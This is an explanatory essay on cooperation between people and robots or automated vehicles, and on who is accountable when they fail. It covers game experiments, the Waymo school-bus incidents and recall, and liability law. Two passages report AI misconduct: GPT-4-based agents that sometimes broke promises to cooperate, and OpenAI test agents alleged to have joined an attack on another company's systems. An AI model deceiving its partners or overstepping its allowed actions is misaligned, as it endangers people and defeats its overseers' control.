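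Earlier results from Japan also differ. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) tested people in both countries and found that participants in each cooperated less with machines than with people. The gap shrank when the machine had a virtual face of the participant's own ethnicity. It disappeared when the machine's expressions, such as joy after both sides had cooperated, signalled a wish to cooperate.

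A company therefore can't assume a driving style that works in Tokyo will work in Phoenix. A robot that always yields would probably lose less in a place where people feel guilty about exploiting it, but the company would need to test this locally.

### Machines that cooperate conditionally

One way to avoid exploitation is to hide that the agent is a machine. *Human-Machine Interactions*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that bots posing as people got more cooperation from their partners, and that cooperation fell once the bots revealed that they were bots. A company could make its robotaxis look like ordinary cars. But Karpus and colleagues warn that if people are unsure whether they are dealing with a machine, they may start to exploit other people too.

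Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* that an openly artificial agent can get people to cooperate as much as a person can, if it doesn't cooperate unconditionally. They recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing. Some students played with people and others with agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4, which were instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents gave weight to both sides' payoffs, but slightly more to their own.

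Students who knew they were playing with machines cooperated with the fair agents about as much as other students did with people. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the agents that always cooperated, and least with the selfish ones. Students with fair partners also gave the highest estimates of how often other participants cooperated, so the fair agents seem to have led students to expect cooperation.

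The fair agents sometimes promised to cooperate and then didn't, mainly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Students cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises, and much less with agents that broke many. This is only a correlation, and breaking even a few promises would be dangerous in cars, because a car that signals that it will wait and then goes could kill someone. It would be safer for a robot to make clear in advance when it will yield and when it will take its turn.

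The experiment gives only limited support for retaliation by machines. Partners changed every round, so nobody had to fear that a particular agent would retaliate later. The fair agents' success shows that people may respect a machine that looks after its own interests, but it doesn't show that they would accept one that punishes them.

### How driver assistance affects turn-taking

Machines can also weaken norms between people. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 150 pairs of people drove small robot cars over the internet. The two cars headed towards each other on a single-lane road. A driver could swerve off the road, which cut the car's speed by 75%. Each driver earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end quickly and nothing if the cars crashed. Pairs stayed together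 for ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

Some cars braked automatically near an obstacle, some steered around it automatically, and some did both. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of rounds in which drivers gave way as part of taking turns.

| Type of car | Without messages | With messages |
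|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking gave drivers time to decide who should go, but automatic steering removed their reason to decide. Let *b* be the value of a clear run, *c* what a driver loses by swerving by hand and *c*\* the loss from an automatic swerve. If the other driver swerves, going straight earns *b* and swerving earns *b* − *c*. If the other driver also goes straight, a late automatic swerve now prevents the crash, so going straight earns *b* − *c*\* instead of 0. As long as *c*\* is no more than *c*, a driver never does better by giving way.

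Drivers can still benefit from this. Taking turns earns each of them an average of *b* − *c*/2, so if an automatic swerve costs less than half as much as a manual one, both earn more by leaving everything to the machine. In the experiment, drivers with automatic steering crashed less and earned more than any other group. With messages available, they averaged 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for manual drivers. But drivers were more satisfied with a partner who had given way to them, regardless of how much they earned.

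The loss of turn-taking matters more when the technology is absent or fails. In a further test, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. They did not give way significantly more often after it was switched off. Shirado and colleagues conclude that the effect on norms persists, though five rounds with 15 pairs can't show how long it lasts.

Robots that always get out of the way protect careless drivers from the consequences of not yielding, and the result suggests that these drivers may carry the habit into encounters with people. A robot that slows down early and leaves both sides time to settle who goes first is less likely to have this effect. The experiment did not test robots that retaliate.

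### Bots that help people coordinate

Machines can also improve how people coordinate. *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes an experiment in which 4,000 people played a colouring game in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Every player chose one of three colours and could see only their neighbours' colours. Each group had five minutes to reach a point where no two neighbours had the same colour, and it earned more the sooner it did so.

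Groups often got stuck. Suppose two neighbours are both green, and each also has an orange neighbour and a purple one. Neither can reduce their conflicts by switching colour, so both stay green, although the group could solve the puzzle if someone temporarily accepted a new conflict.

In some networks, the researchers replaced three people with bots. The bots usually picked the colour that caused the fewest conflicts, but some picked at random 10% or 30% of the time. Bots with 10% randomness in the best-connected positions cut the median time to a solution from 232 seconds to 103 and raised the share of groups that finished from 67% to 85%. The bots' random choices made the people around them try new colours, which also resolved conflicts between people with no direct link to a bot.

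None of the other eight combinations of randomness and position made a significant difference. With nine comparisons, at least one would look this strong by luck roughly 13% of the time. However, a follow-up with 340 more people produced similar solution times, even though these players knew some of the others were bots.

The bots that never chose at random could keep people stuck for longer, so a robot that rigidly does what looks best locally may hold a group back. But bots with a fixed choice did as well as those with 10% randomness when the researchers had worked out that choice in advance from the whole network. This supports social laws such as the one-way streets on Shoham and Tennenholtz's grid, which were also planned for the whole system. On a road, the useful equivalent of randomness is an occasional departure from routine to end a deadlock, such as letting another car go first,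 rather than erratic driving.

The colouring game had no conflict of interest, so nobody could exploit the bots. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied a harder case, in which 1,024 people in 64 networks decided whether to contribute to a public good. Bots that intervened in people's choice of partners raised cooperation from 60.4% to 79.4%. Changing who deals with whom may therefore be an alternative to punishment. It would suit online groups better than road junctions, where drivers can't choose whom they meet.

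### Choosing a machine's behaviour in advance

People may also behave differently when a machine acts for them. Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied this with 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that in the first of their five experiments, each of 96 Americans played a Prisoner's Dilemma with three others. People cooperated more when they programmed an automated vehicle beforehand than when they made each decision themselves.

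Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* summarises the other four. Programming in advance made people care less about short-term selfish rewards, which helps explain the effect. The effect persisted when people could reprogram their vehicles during the game, and it also appeared in a dilemma unrelated to cars. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a benefit from delegation in another game, but notes that results in this field depend on the situation.

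These findings support rules that people set before a trip, since a driver who would block a merging car on impulse might tell a robot to let it in. But people also adjusted their programs in response to others' behaviour, so owners may make their robots less considerate if drivers keep taking advantage of them. The experiments also provide little evidence about robotaxis, because a company chooses how those cars drive, and it may care more about journey times than an individual owner would.

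### From games to streets

Even making the game slightly more realistic can change the results. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) ran the driving game with 120 pairs, half with physical miniature cars and half with virtual ones. All the drivers played from home through a web browser. The table shows the results for cars without automatic steering.

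| | Virtual cars | Physical cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, without messages | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| Crashes, with messages | 22.7% | 10.7% |
| Turn-taking, without messages | 15.3% | 4.7% |
| Turn-taking, with messages | 17.3% | 24.7% |

Messages made turn-taking about five times as common with physical cars, but the researchers would have concluded that messages barely affect it if they had used only virtual cars. Automatic steering eliminated turn-taking in both settings, so that result looks more robust, although each combination of conditions had only 15 pairs.

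Real streets differ from all these games in ways that could make exploitation less or more common. A driver who pushes in front of a robot risks injury and a fine, not just a bonus of a dollar or two, which should reduce exploitation. But drivers can also learn from repeated meetings that a robot will brake, which should increase it. The games are therefore better evidence about people's motives than about how often people will exploit robots in traffic.

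Direct evidence from roads is more limited. Wang and colleagues state that drivers deny automated vehicles the right of way at junctions more often than they deny it to other people. They cite a 2019 newspaper report that drivers and pedestrians "bullied" Uber's cars, and a 2020 paper on whether people are ready to bully automated vehicles. A news report can't establish how common the behaviour is, and people who are ready to bully a vehicle may not do it. Waymo's change to more assertive driving fits the idea that passive cars do badly, but Ludwick said the reason was that they disrupt traffic, not that people exploit them.

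People don't always take advantage of robots in public, either. The pedestrian in Chicago who stepped aside for a delivery robot gave it more room than the draft standards would require. A robot's size and speed, and people's surprise at seeing it, may matter as much as their views about what a machine deserves. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare how often people give way to self-driving and human-driven cars at the same junctions. The cars would need to be the same except for whether people can tell that a machine is driving.

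## Holding people and companies accountable

When a robot misjudges the people around it, or they misjudge the robot, someone may get hurt, and the robot can't compensate that person. On one view, the people and organisations that build, own and supervise a robot should therefore answer for everything it does, however little they knew about the particular decision.

There are good reasons to hold companies accountable for their robots. The company that puts a robotaxi on the road decides how much risk the car may take with other people, earns money from the trips, and is the only party that can correct the software. If courts accepted "the robot did it" as an excuse, companies could reduce what they owe by handing more decisions to machines. This is the danger in blaming the computer, one of Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability.

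Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that unpredictability alone does not excuse people from responsibility for the harm a learning machine does. Someone who uses a dangerous device, knowing that it runs on a randomising algorithm, can't predict or control it but is still responsible for the harm it does, because they chose to use it. Critics object that it is unfair to blame anyone when nobody can predict exactly what a learning machine will do. This objection works only if robots also act independently of people, and Nyholm argues that today's robots don't.

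### Robots as supervised partners

Nyholm distinguishes several kinds of agency:

- Basic agency: pursuing a goal in a way that responds to one's surroundings.
- Principled agency: pursuing a goal within rules.
- Supervised and deferential agency: doing this while someone with authority watches and can step in.
- Responsible agency: being able to understand criticism of one's conduct, and to defend the conduct or change it.

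In traffic, an automated car has the first three. In 2017 it lacked the fourth because it could not discuss its reasons. A car with a current language model could discuss them, but it still couldn't bear the consequences of being wrong.

Nyholm compares a self-driving car to a small child. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting alone, but one who rakes leaves because the parent asked is acting together with the parent, even if the child does most of the work. The car is like the child with the rake because its passenger chooses the destination, while engineers and lawmakers decide how it should drive. In Nyholm's next example, an adult takes a child along to rob a bank. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult is responsible because the adult started the robbery and directs it.

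This shows that some human is responsible, but not which one. Nyholm describes two crashes from 2016 after which companies gave opposite answers. When one of Google's test cars hit a bus, Google accepted "some responsibility". When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the car, Tesla said the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks the person in the car is responsible if they supervise it and would take over when necessary, while the makers are responsible if they monitor the car and keep updating it.

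The first of these verdicts is hasty. Terms of sale can't make drivers able to take over just before a crash. After the crash, Tesla also promised to improve its sensors, so by Nyholm's own test the company was supervising the car too.

Nyholm offers a set of questions for divided cases like this. The table applies them to a robotaxi and to a private car that its driver must supervise.

| Question | Waymo robotaxi | Private car on autopilot |
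|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the car? | Waymo | The driver |
| Who can take over or stop it? | Mainly Waymo | The driver |
| Whose preferences does its driving style follow? | Waymo's | Mostly the manufacturer's |
| Who is best placed to observe how it drives? | Waymo | The driver for one trip, the manufacturer for the fleet |
| Who understands how it works? | Waymo | The manufacturer |

Nyholm adds that ownership and people's roles also affect who is responsible. Waymo owns its cars, so every answer points to Waymo. For the private car, the answers point to different parties, and Nyholm leaves open how to weigh them. He also concedes that a robot nobody could stop or update might leave a real responsibility gap. Some philosophers think such gaps can arise with existing machines.

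The accountability questions concern one robot and the people responsible for it. When the robots Red and Blue meet at the junction, each operator supervises only their own robot, and nobody supervises the encounter.

### Meaningful human control

Another group of philosophers starts from the whole traffic system. They use the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Some governments and campaigners wanted a human "in the loop" for every attack, but a person who has three seconds and a blurred picture controls very little. These philosophers therefore set two conditions that don't depend on who is pressing the buttons:

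- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, including their values and the law, and changes when those reasons change.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and knows that they are morally responsible for its behaviour.

An engineer who finished work on a car two years ago can meet both conditions, and someone in the driver's seat can fail both, so more automation doesn't have to mean less human control.

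Tracking gets harder when there are many road users, since their reasons conflict. The philosophers illustrate a solution with a zebra crossing, where they rank the people involved in four levels:

1. pedestrians and other vulnerable road users
2. drivers and passengers
3. vehicle designers
4. road authorities and lawmakers, who represent society

The system should follow the reasons of the lowest-numbered level that are compatible with those of every higher-numbered level. If a pedestrian is crossing lawfully, the cars stop even if a passenger wants to drive on, because society and the designers side with the pedestrian. If someone stands on the crossing just to hold up traffic, their reasons conflict with society's, and priority passes to the people in the cars. They may honk or steer carefully around the person, but they may not hit anyone, because the law protects even a pedestrian who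 is behaving badly.

This solves part of the problem of robots that always give way. Someone who blocks a robot for fun loses their priority but is still protected from harm. However, the car has to work out why people act as they do. A person standing on a crossing may be trying to annoy drivers or looking for a dropped contact lens, and the two might look much the same on camera.

The rule also ranks levels but not the people within them. Red's passengers and designers have the same claims as Blue's, so only a fourth-level rule, such as priority to the right, can settle which goes first. Even between levels, someone has to decide which reasons count. A pedestrian, for example, would nearly always prefer slower cars. The philosophers answer that pedestrians also value things besides safety, so the system might allow some speeding where the risk is low. Their method doesn't determine how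 much risk to accept, so someone has to make that judgment.

Tracing is also demanding in traffic, because if pedestrians help control what the cars do, they need to understand that role. The philosophers suggest educating them for it. Education won't work for a six-year-old getting on a school bus. Children need protection that other people have set up beforehand and that doesn't depend on what the children know.

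### A stopped school bus in Austin

At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students on an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what followed from video. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the events came in this order:

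1. An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus drove past it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

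Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the full report to take 12 to 24 months.

Nobody owes compensation, because nobody was hurt. But passing a bus while children are boarding is illegal because it endangers them, and whether a child stepped out at that moment was a matter of luck. The assistant, Waymo and the five other drivers can therefore all be held accountable.

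The five drivers are the simplest to judge because each had a duty to stop and didn't. Each is accountable to the police for that, whatever the others did. It is less clear whether the first four also share responsibility for what the Waymo did. According to a Reuters report in The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, which doesn't establish that the cars prompted the question.

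The passing cars could also have misled the assistant. Suppose the assistant had a poor picture and was 90% sure that the signals were on. Suppose drivers pass a bus 30% of the time when its signals are on and always when they are off. If the drivers decide independently, each passing car multiplies the odds that the signals are on by 0.3. After four cars, the odds fall from 9 to 9 × 0.3⁴ = 0.073, a probability of about 7%. If the last three drivers were only copying the first, they add no information, and the probability should be 73%. An assistant who treated the four drivers as independent would then greatly underestimate the chance that the signals were on. The NTSB doesn't report what the assistant could see, so this is only one possible explanation.

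Even if this explanation is right, it does more to excuse the assistant than to blame the drivers. Human drivers in Austin illegally pass school buses often enough that a company has to design its system to handle it. A robot or assistant that treats other people's violations as evidence that there is no rule will break the rule whenever enough people around it do.

### Blame for the nearest person

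The assistant's answer was a cause of the violation, since the car had stopped and moved off after receiving it. That doesn't settle the inquiry, because the NTSB has still to determine the probable cause. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet noted this in an article on 5 March, two days after the NTSB released its account, but gave the article the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

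In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame often falls on a human who had only limited control over it, as can happen to people in the assistant's position. The term comes from the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the nearest operator. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447. In both, people focused on the mistakes of the operators or pilots, although the design of the controls had made those mistakes more likely.

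One can test for a crumple zone by comparing a person's share of the blame with their share of the control. The assistant controlled very little, because they were more than a thousand miles away and saw only what the system sent. Waymo had decided how to word the question, when the car would send it and how the car would use the answer. But the assistant had more control than Elish's idea suggests in one respect, because a correct answer should have kept the car where it was.

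How much blame the remote assistant deserves depends on facts that the NTSB has not published. If the picture clearly showed flashing red lights and the assistant barely looked, the assistant was careless. If the picture was dark or arrived late, or if Waymo expected an answer within a couple of seconds, Waymo deserves most of the blame. School Bus Fleet later reported that a Senate investigation had raised concerns about how companies use remote assistants.

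Blaming the assistant also does little to prevent a repeat, because people who answer many such questions will sometimes be wrong. Prevention depends on whether one wrong answer is enough to send a car past a bus. Suppose passing a bus with its signals on is, on average, 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. The car should then go only if the chance that the signals are on is below 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. If the car starts out undecided and assistants are wrong 1% of the time, a "No" reduces the chance from 50% to 1%, which is still ten times too high. If a second assistant independently gives the same answer, the chance falls to about 0.01%, which is low enough.

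Given these numbers, a company that lets its cars go after a single "No" has made a mistake before any assistant starts work. Asking two people adds to the staff's workload, and requests overwhelmed Waymo's staff during the power cut in San Francisco. But the car could instead wait for the bus to leave, which rarely takes more than a minute or two.

### What Waymo knew

Waymo had known for months that its cars were passing school buses. It explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid obstructing buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on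 to avoid obstructing it.

This was a failure of tracking. People have a reason to keep out of the way of school buses, and the car responded to that reason when it should have put the children's safety first. The error also came from the kind of prediction that is supposed to help robots coordinate with people.

Tracing was much easier, because the recall report names the bodies that made the decisions:

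| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix |
| 5–17 November | All 3,067 affected vehicles receive it |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a formal recall |

Waymo counted 12 police citations connected with the fault and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure the cars would obey the law. Waymo declined and said its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

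The 12 January incident happened about a month later. On 9 November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had said the fix was complete.

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, but the violation totals don't show which are worse. The Austin district has recorded thousands of school bus violations in a school year, and officials say that people committed the vast majority, but human drivers also meet school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison would need published figures for violations per encounter. Even if the robots did better, that would justify keeping them on the road in general more than it would justify keeping them near schools during the few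 hours a day when buses run, once the company knew they had a specific fault.

By the definition of blameworthiness used for the muddy camera, the case against Waymo is stronger than the case against the assistant. The company knew about the problem and could have avoided it while losing only some business. The difference reflects Thompson's point that responsibility depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is "the pass on 12 January", we look at one person in Michigan, but if it is "the passing of school buses after a failed fix", we look at the people who decided to keep the cars running near schools.

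### Naming the answerable party in law

Investigators can spend a year or more tracing a decision through a company. Legislators can save some of this effort by specifying in advance which person or company will be held accountable.

Under SB 2807, a bill from the Texas Legislature, the automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator when officials assess compliance with traffic law. Any citation, however, goes to the owner or to the company that holds the state's authorization.

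California used to have no such arrangement, so the officers in San Bruno couldn't cite anyone for the Waymo's U-turn. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, describes the procedure. The officer addresses the notice to the manufacturer and can leave it in the car with the registration papers. The manufacturer must send it to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority because the car seemed to put people in danger. A company that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

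The memo mentions no fine for the traffic violation, though a human driver who made the same U-turn would have to pay one. A fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to a company of Waymo's size, and the department has stronger sanctions. It can limit how many cars a company runs, where they go, how fast they drive and in what weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It could, for instance, keep a fleet away from schools at certain hours, while the Austin district could only ask for something similar. The same regulations set training and licensing standards for remote assistants, so a company now also answers for training them poorly.

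These notices fit the definition of accountability better than a fine would. The company has to report what its car did, and the department can ask further questions and impose consequences. But the department relies on the company to pass on the notice, and officials can still decide not to act on it.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with the split answers in the table of Nyholm's questions. For each type of self-driving vehicle, an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives itself. The person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and they must take over when the car properly signals them to. If there is no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee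 the journey. Under the Act, all automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

The immunity removes one moral crumple zone, because prosecutors can't blame a passenger for failing to catch the car's mistake. Another could appear at the handover if the car gives too little warning, because a driver who has been reading becomes responsible again once the time for taking over has run out. These rules have had little practical testing. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations before it takes effect. The government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027, after introducing permits for pilot passenger services.

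### When several producers are liable

The Texas and California rules each name one responsible party per car. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive also covers harm that several companies cause together. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In complicated cases, courts may presume part of what the person has to show.

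Suppose Red and Blue, from different manufacturers, crash at the junction and injure a cyclist, causing her a loss of €90,000. A court finds that both robots had defective software. The two manufacturers are then jointly and severally liable, so the cyclist can claim the full €90,000 from either. If she chooses Red's manufacturer, that company can try to recover a share from Blue's. If Blue's manufacturer has gone bankrupt, Red's manufacturer bears the loss and the cyclist still gets the money. The maker of a defective component, such as a camera, can be liable alongside them.

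A human driver's mistake doesn't reduce what the cyclist can claim from the manufacturers either. Only the cyclist's own fault can reduce the claim. If a driver started the accident by running a red light, the manufacturers may claim against that driver, but they can't require the cyclist to do so instead. Manufacturers also can't avoid liability because a defect arrived after the sale, if it came with a software update they controlled.

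This shifts the problem of many hands from the victim to the companies, which have the records and lawyers to deal with it. It doesn't solve the problem, because the directive leaves national law to determine how the companies divide the compensation. The directive also applies only if there was a defect and somebody suffered damage, so it would not cover the school bus case in Austin, where nobody was hurt. The yellow car that hits a stopped vehicle after the car ahead swerves away might not count as defective, since it followed all its rules. The directive is also aimed at manufacturers and suppliers, so a claim over the mud on Red's camera would probably have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

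### A suit over many agents

California is testing how far a company can be held accountable when many of its machines act together. In July 2026, hundreds of software agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on another company's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* treats the attack as OpenAI's own act and calls it foreseeable, because OpenAI allegedly knew that the models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up related profits. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. If the court accepts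 the state's argument, nobody will have to work out which agent did what. But these agents all belonged to one company, whereas robots that meet at a junction may belong to several, each of which can blame the others' machines for the harm.

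## Outcomes for which no individual seems responsible

Some philosophers argue that investigators could trace every decision behind a harm and still find nobody responsible for it. People often confuse the two arguments for this view. The first is that an autonomous machine whose behavior nobody can predict may cause a harm for which no human meets the usual conditions of responsibility. This is called a responsibility gap, and it could arise with a single robot on an empty road. The second is that several agents' choices may together produce an outcome for which no individual meets those conditions. This is called a responsibility void, and even a committee that uses no machines could create one.

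### Machines that nobody can predict

Andreas Matthias introduced the responsibility gap in 2004. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the central passage, which amounts to this argument:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, and they can't control what they can't predict.
2. The manufacturer and operator of a learning machine can't predict what it will do, even in principle.
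3. Therefore neither is responsible for what it does.

Matthias thought society would have to live with the gap, because giving up such machines was not realistic. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. He argued that it would be unfair to blame programmers or commanding officers for targets the weapon chose itself, and that punishing the weapon would make no sense. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that somebody can answer for each death.

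The premise that harm can't be predicted is weaker than it looks. Waymo can't predict which trip will end in an injury, but it can expect about seven injury crashes in the next ten million miles, based on its current crash rate. Nyholm and List both deny that unpredictability alone is a sufficient excuse.

List still thinks gaps are possible, and adapts a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists if all of the following are true:

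- Something that can act, but that nobody treats as responsible, does a certain thing.
- Nobody else is fully responsible for it.
- A normal human being who did the same thing would have been responsible.

Suppose a company tests its delivery robots thoroughly, monitors them and corrects every fault it finds. A robot still swerves into a cyclist once in fifty million encounters. A person who swerved like that would have been careless, but nobody at the company was careless. This case fits the definition, and such cases are much rarer than the ones Matthias had in mind, since his argument would excuse the makers of every learning machine.

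### Four kinds of gap

Even when nobody deserves blame, somebody may still have to explain what happened or pay for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distinguish four problems in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021):

- A culpability gap: nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- A moral accountability gap: the people involved can't explain why the system acted as it did, so they can't answer to those it affected.
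- A public accountability gap: citizens can't get an explanation from the institutions that use or oversee the system.
- An active responsibility gap: the people who build and use the system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or the motivation to fulfil it.

These gaps have different technical and organisational causes, so closing one may leave another open. For example, California's notices of noncompliance help with public accountability because they require a company to report what its car did, but they don't help a remote assistant understand why the car sent a question.

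A culpability gap is the only gap certain to arise in the cyclist's case. The company may be able to explain the failure, and it can compensate the cyclist and correct the software. Matthias concluded that the manufacturer could be neither morally responsible nor liable, but liability doesn't depend on blame.

### Doing one's best and still failing

Voids don't depend on anything being unpredictable about machines. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, hold a person responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

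- Agency: the person made an autonomous choice.
- Causal contribution: the choice passes the NESS test, which counts an action as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.
- Opportunity to avoid: the person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

In one example of the NESS test, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No single walker was needed, but each was a necessary part of a pair that could have lifted the trunk, so under the test all three helped cause the rescue.

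To make the last condition precise, they define the "avoidance potential" of an action as the number of feasible combinations of other people's choices in which the action would not be a cause of the outcome. A person who contributed to an outcome is responsible for it if a reasonable alternative had a higher avoidance potential, even if that alternative would not have prevented the outcome. If two snipers shoot the same victim at once, each is responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death by holding fire.

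A void arises when everyone contributed to an outcome and nobody had a better option. *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) describes two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Neither could have chosen a place with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failure.

The same thing can happen at the unmarked junction if Red and Blue have human drivers, so that both meet the condition of agency, and there is no priority rule. Each driver thinks the other is equally likely to go or yield. They fail to coordinate if both go or both yield. Each has a 50% chance of contributing to that failure whatever they choose, so if they fail, there is a responsibility void.

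A priority rule removes this gap in responsibility. Suppose drivers on the right go 95% of the time and drivers on the left yield 95% of the time. A driver on the left who goes has a 95% chance of contributing to a failure, compared with 5% for yielding, and is therefore responsible if one happens. The driver on the right is not responsible, because going carried only a 5% chance of failure. Besides preventing failures, norms can therefore make somebody responsible for those that still occur.

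The verdict changes if we describe the outcome as "a crash" instead of "a failure to coordinate". A driver who yields can't contribute to a crash in this game, so if both go, both are responsible, unless it was unreasonable to expect the driver with priority to yield. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave open what counts as reasonable, but the priority rule can settle that, as it did for Blue.

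### When a group's verdict differs from its members'

A voting procedure can also produce a decision for which no individual voter seems responsible. Suppose three software modules in a robot each judge whether the path is clear and whether the robot has the right of way. The robot should go only if both conditions are true.

| | Path clear? | Right of way? | Module's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
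| Module A | Yes | Yes | Go |
| Module B | Yes | No | Stop |
| Module C | No | Yes | Stop |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | Stop (2–1) |

If the system takes a majority on each question and combines the results, the robot goes, although two of the three modules would have stopped it. If the modules vote directly on what to do, it stops. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

When three modules vote on two questions, at least one module always supports a decision to go. This can change if they must also judge whether there is room beyond the junction. Each module can then answer "no" to a different question, so every question still gets a 2–1 majority for "yes" and the robot goes, even though each module's own answers imply that it should not. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, give the example of a committee that invites a job candidate whom every member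 would have rejected.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a group can produce an outcome for which no individual is responsible. In his example, three workers vote on whether a danger is serious, whether a safety device would work and whether they can bear the pay cut needed to buy it. Each worker answers "no" to a different question and so opposes the cut, but it goes through because every question gets two "yes" votes. Pettit held that none of the workers was to blame.

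Braham and van Hees reply that each of the three could have avoided contributing to the decision by voting "no" on everything. If such tactical voting is reasonable, all three are responsible, and if it isn't, none of them is. They accept that tactical voting may be less reasonable when a committee wants expert judgments about facts.

This reply doesn't suit the robot, because a module that reports a blocked path just to make the robot stop is useless as a sensor. But the modules don't meet the condition of agency anyway. The obvious people to hold responsible are the engineers who chose the voting rule, since they could work out its effects in advance. Suppose each module gets each of the two questions in the table wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The effects are then:

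| Voting rule | Goes when the path is clear but it lacks the right of way | Waits when it should go |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each question | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Majority on what to do | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Goes only if all three modules say "go" | 0.07% | 47% |

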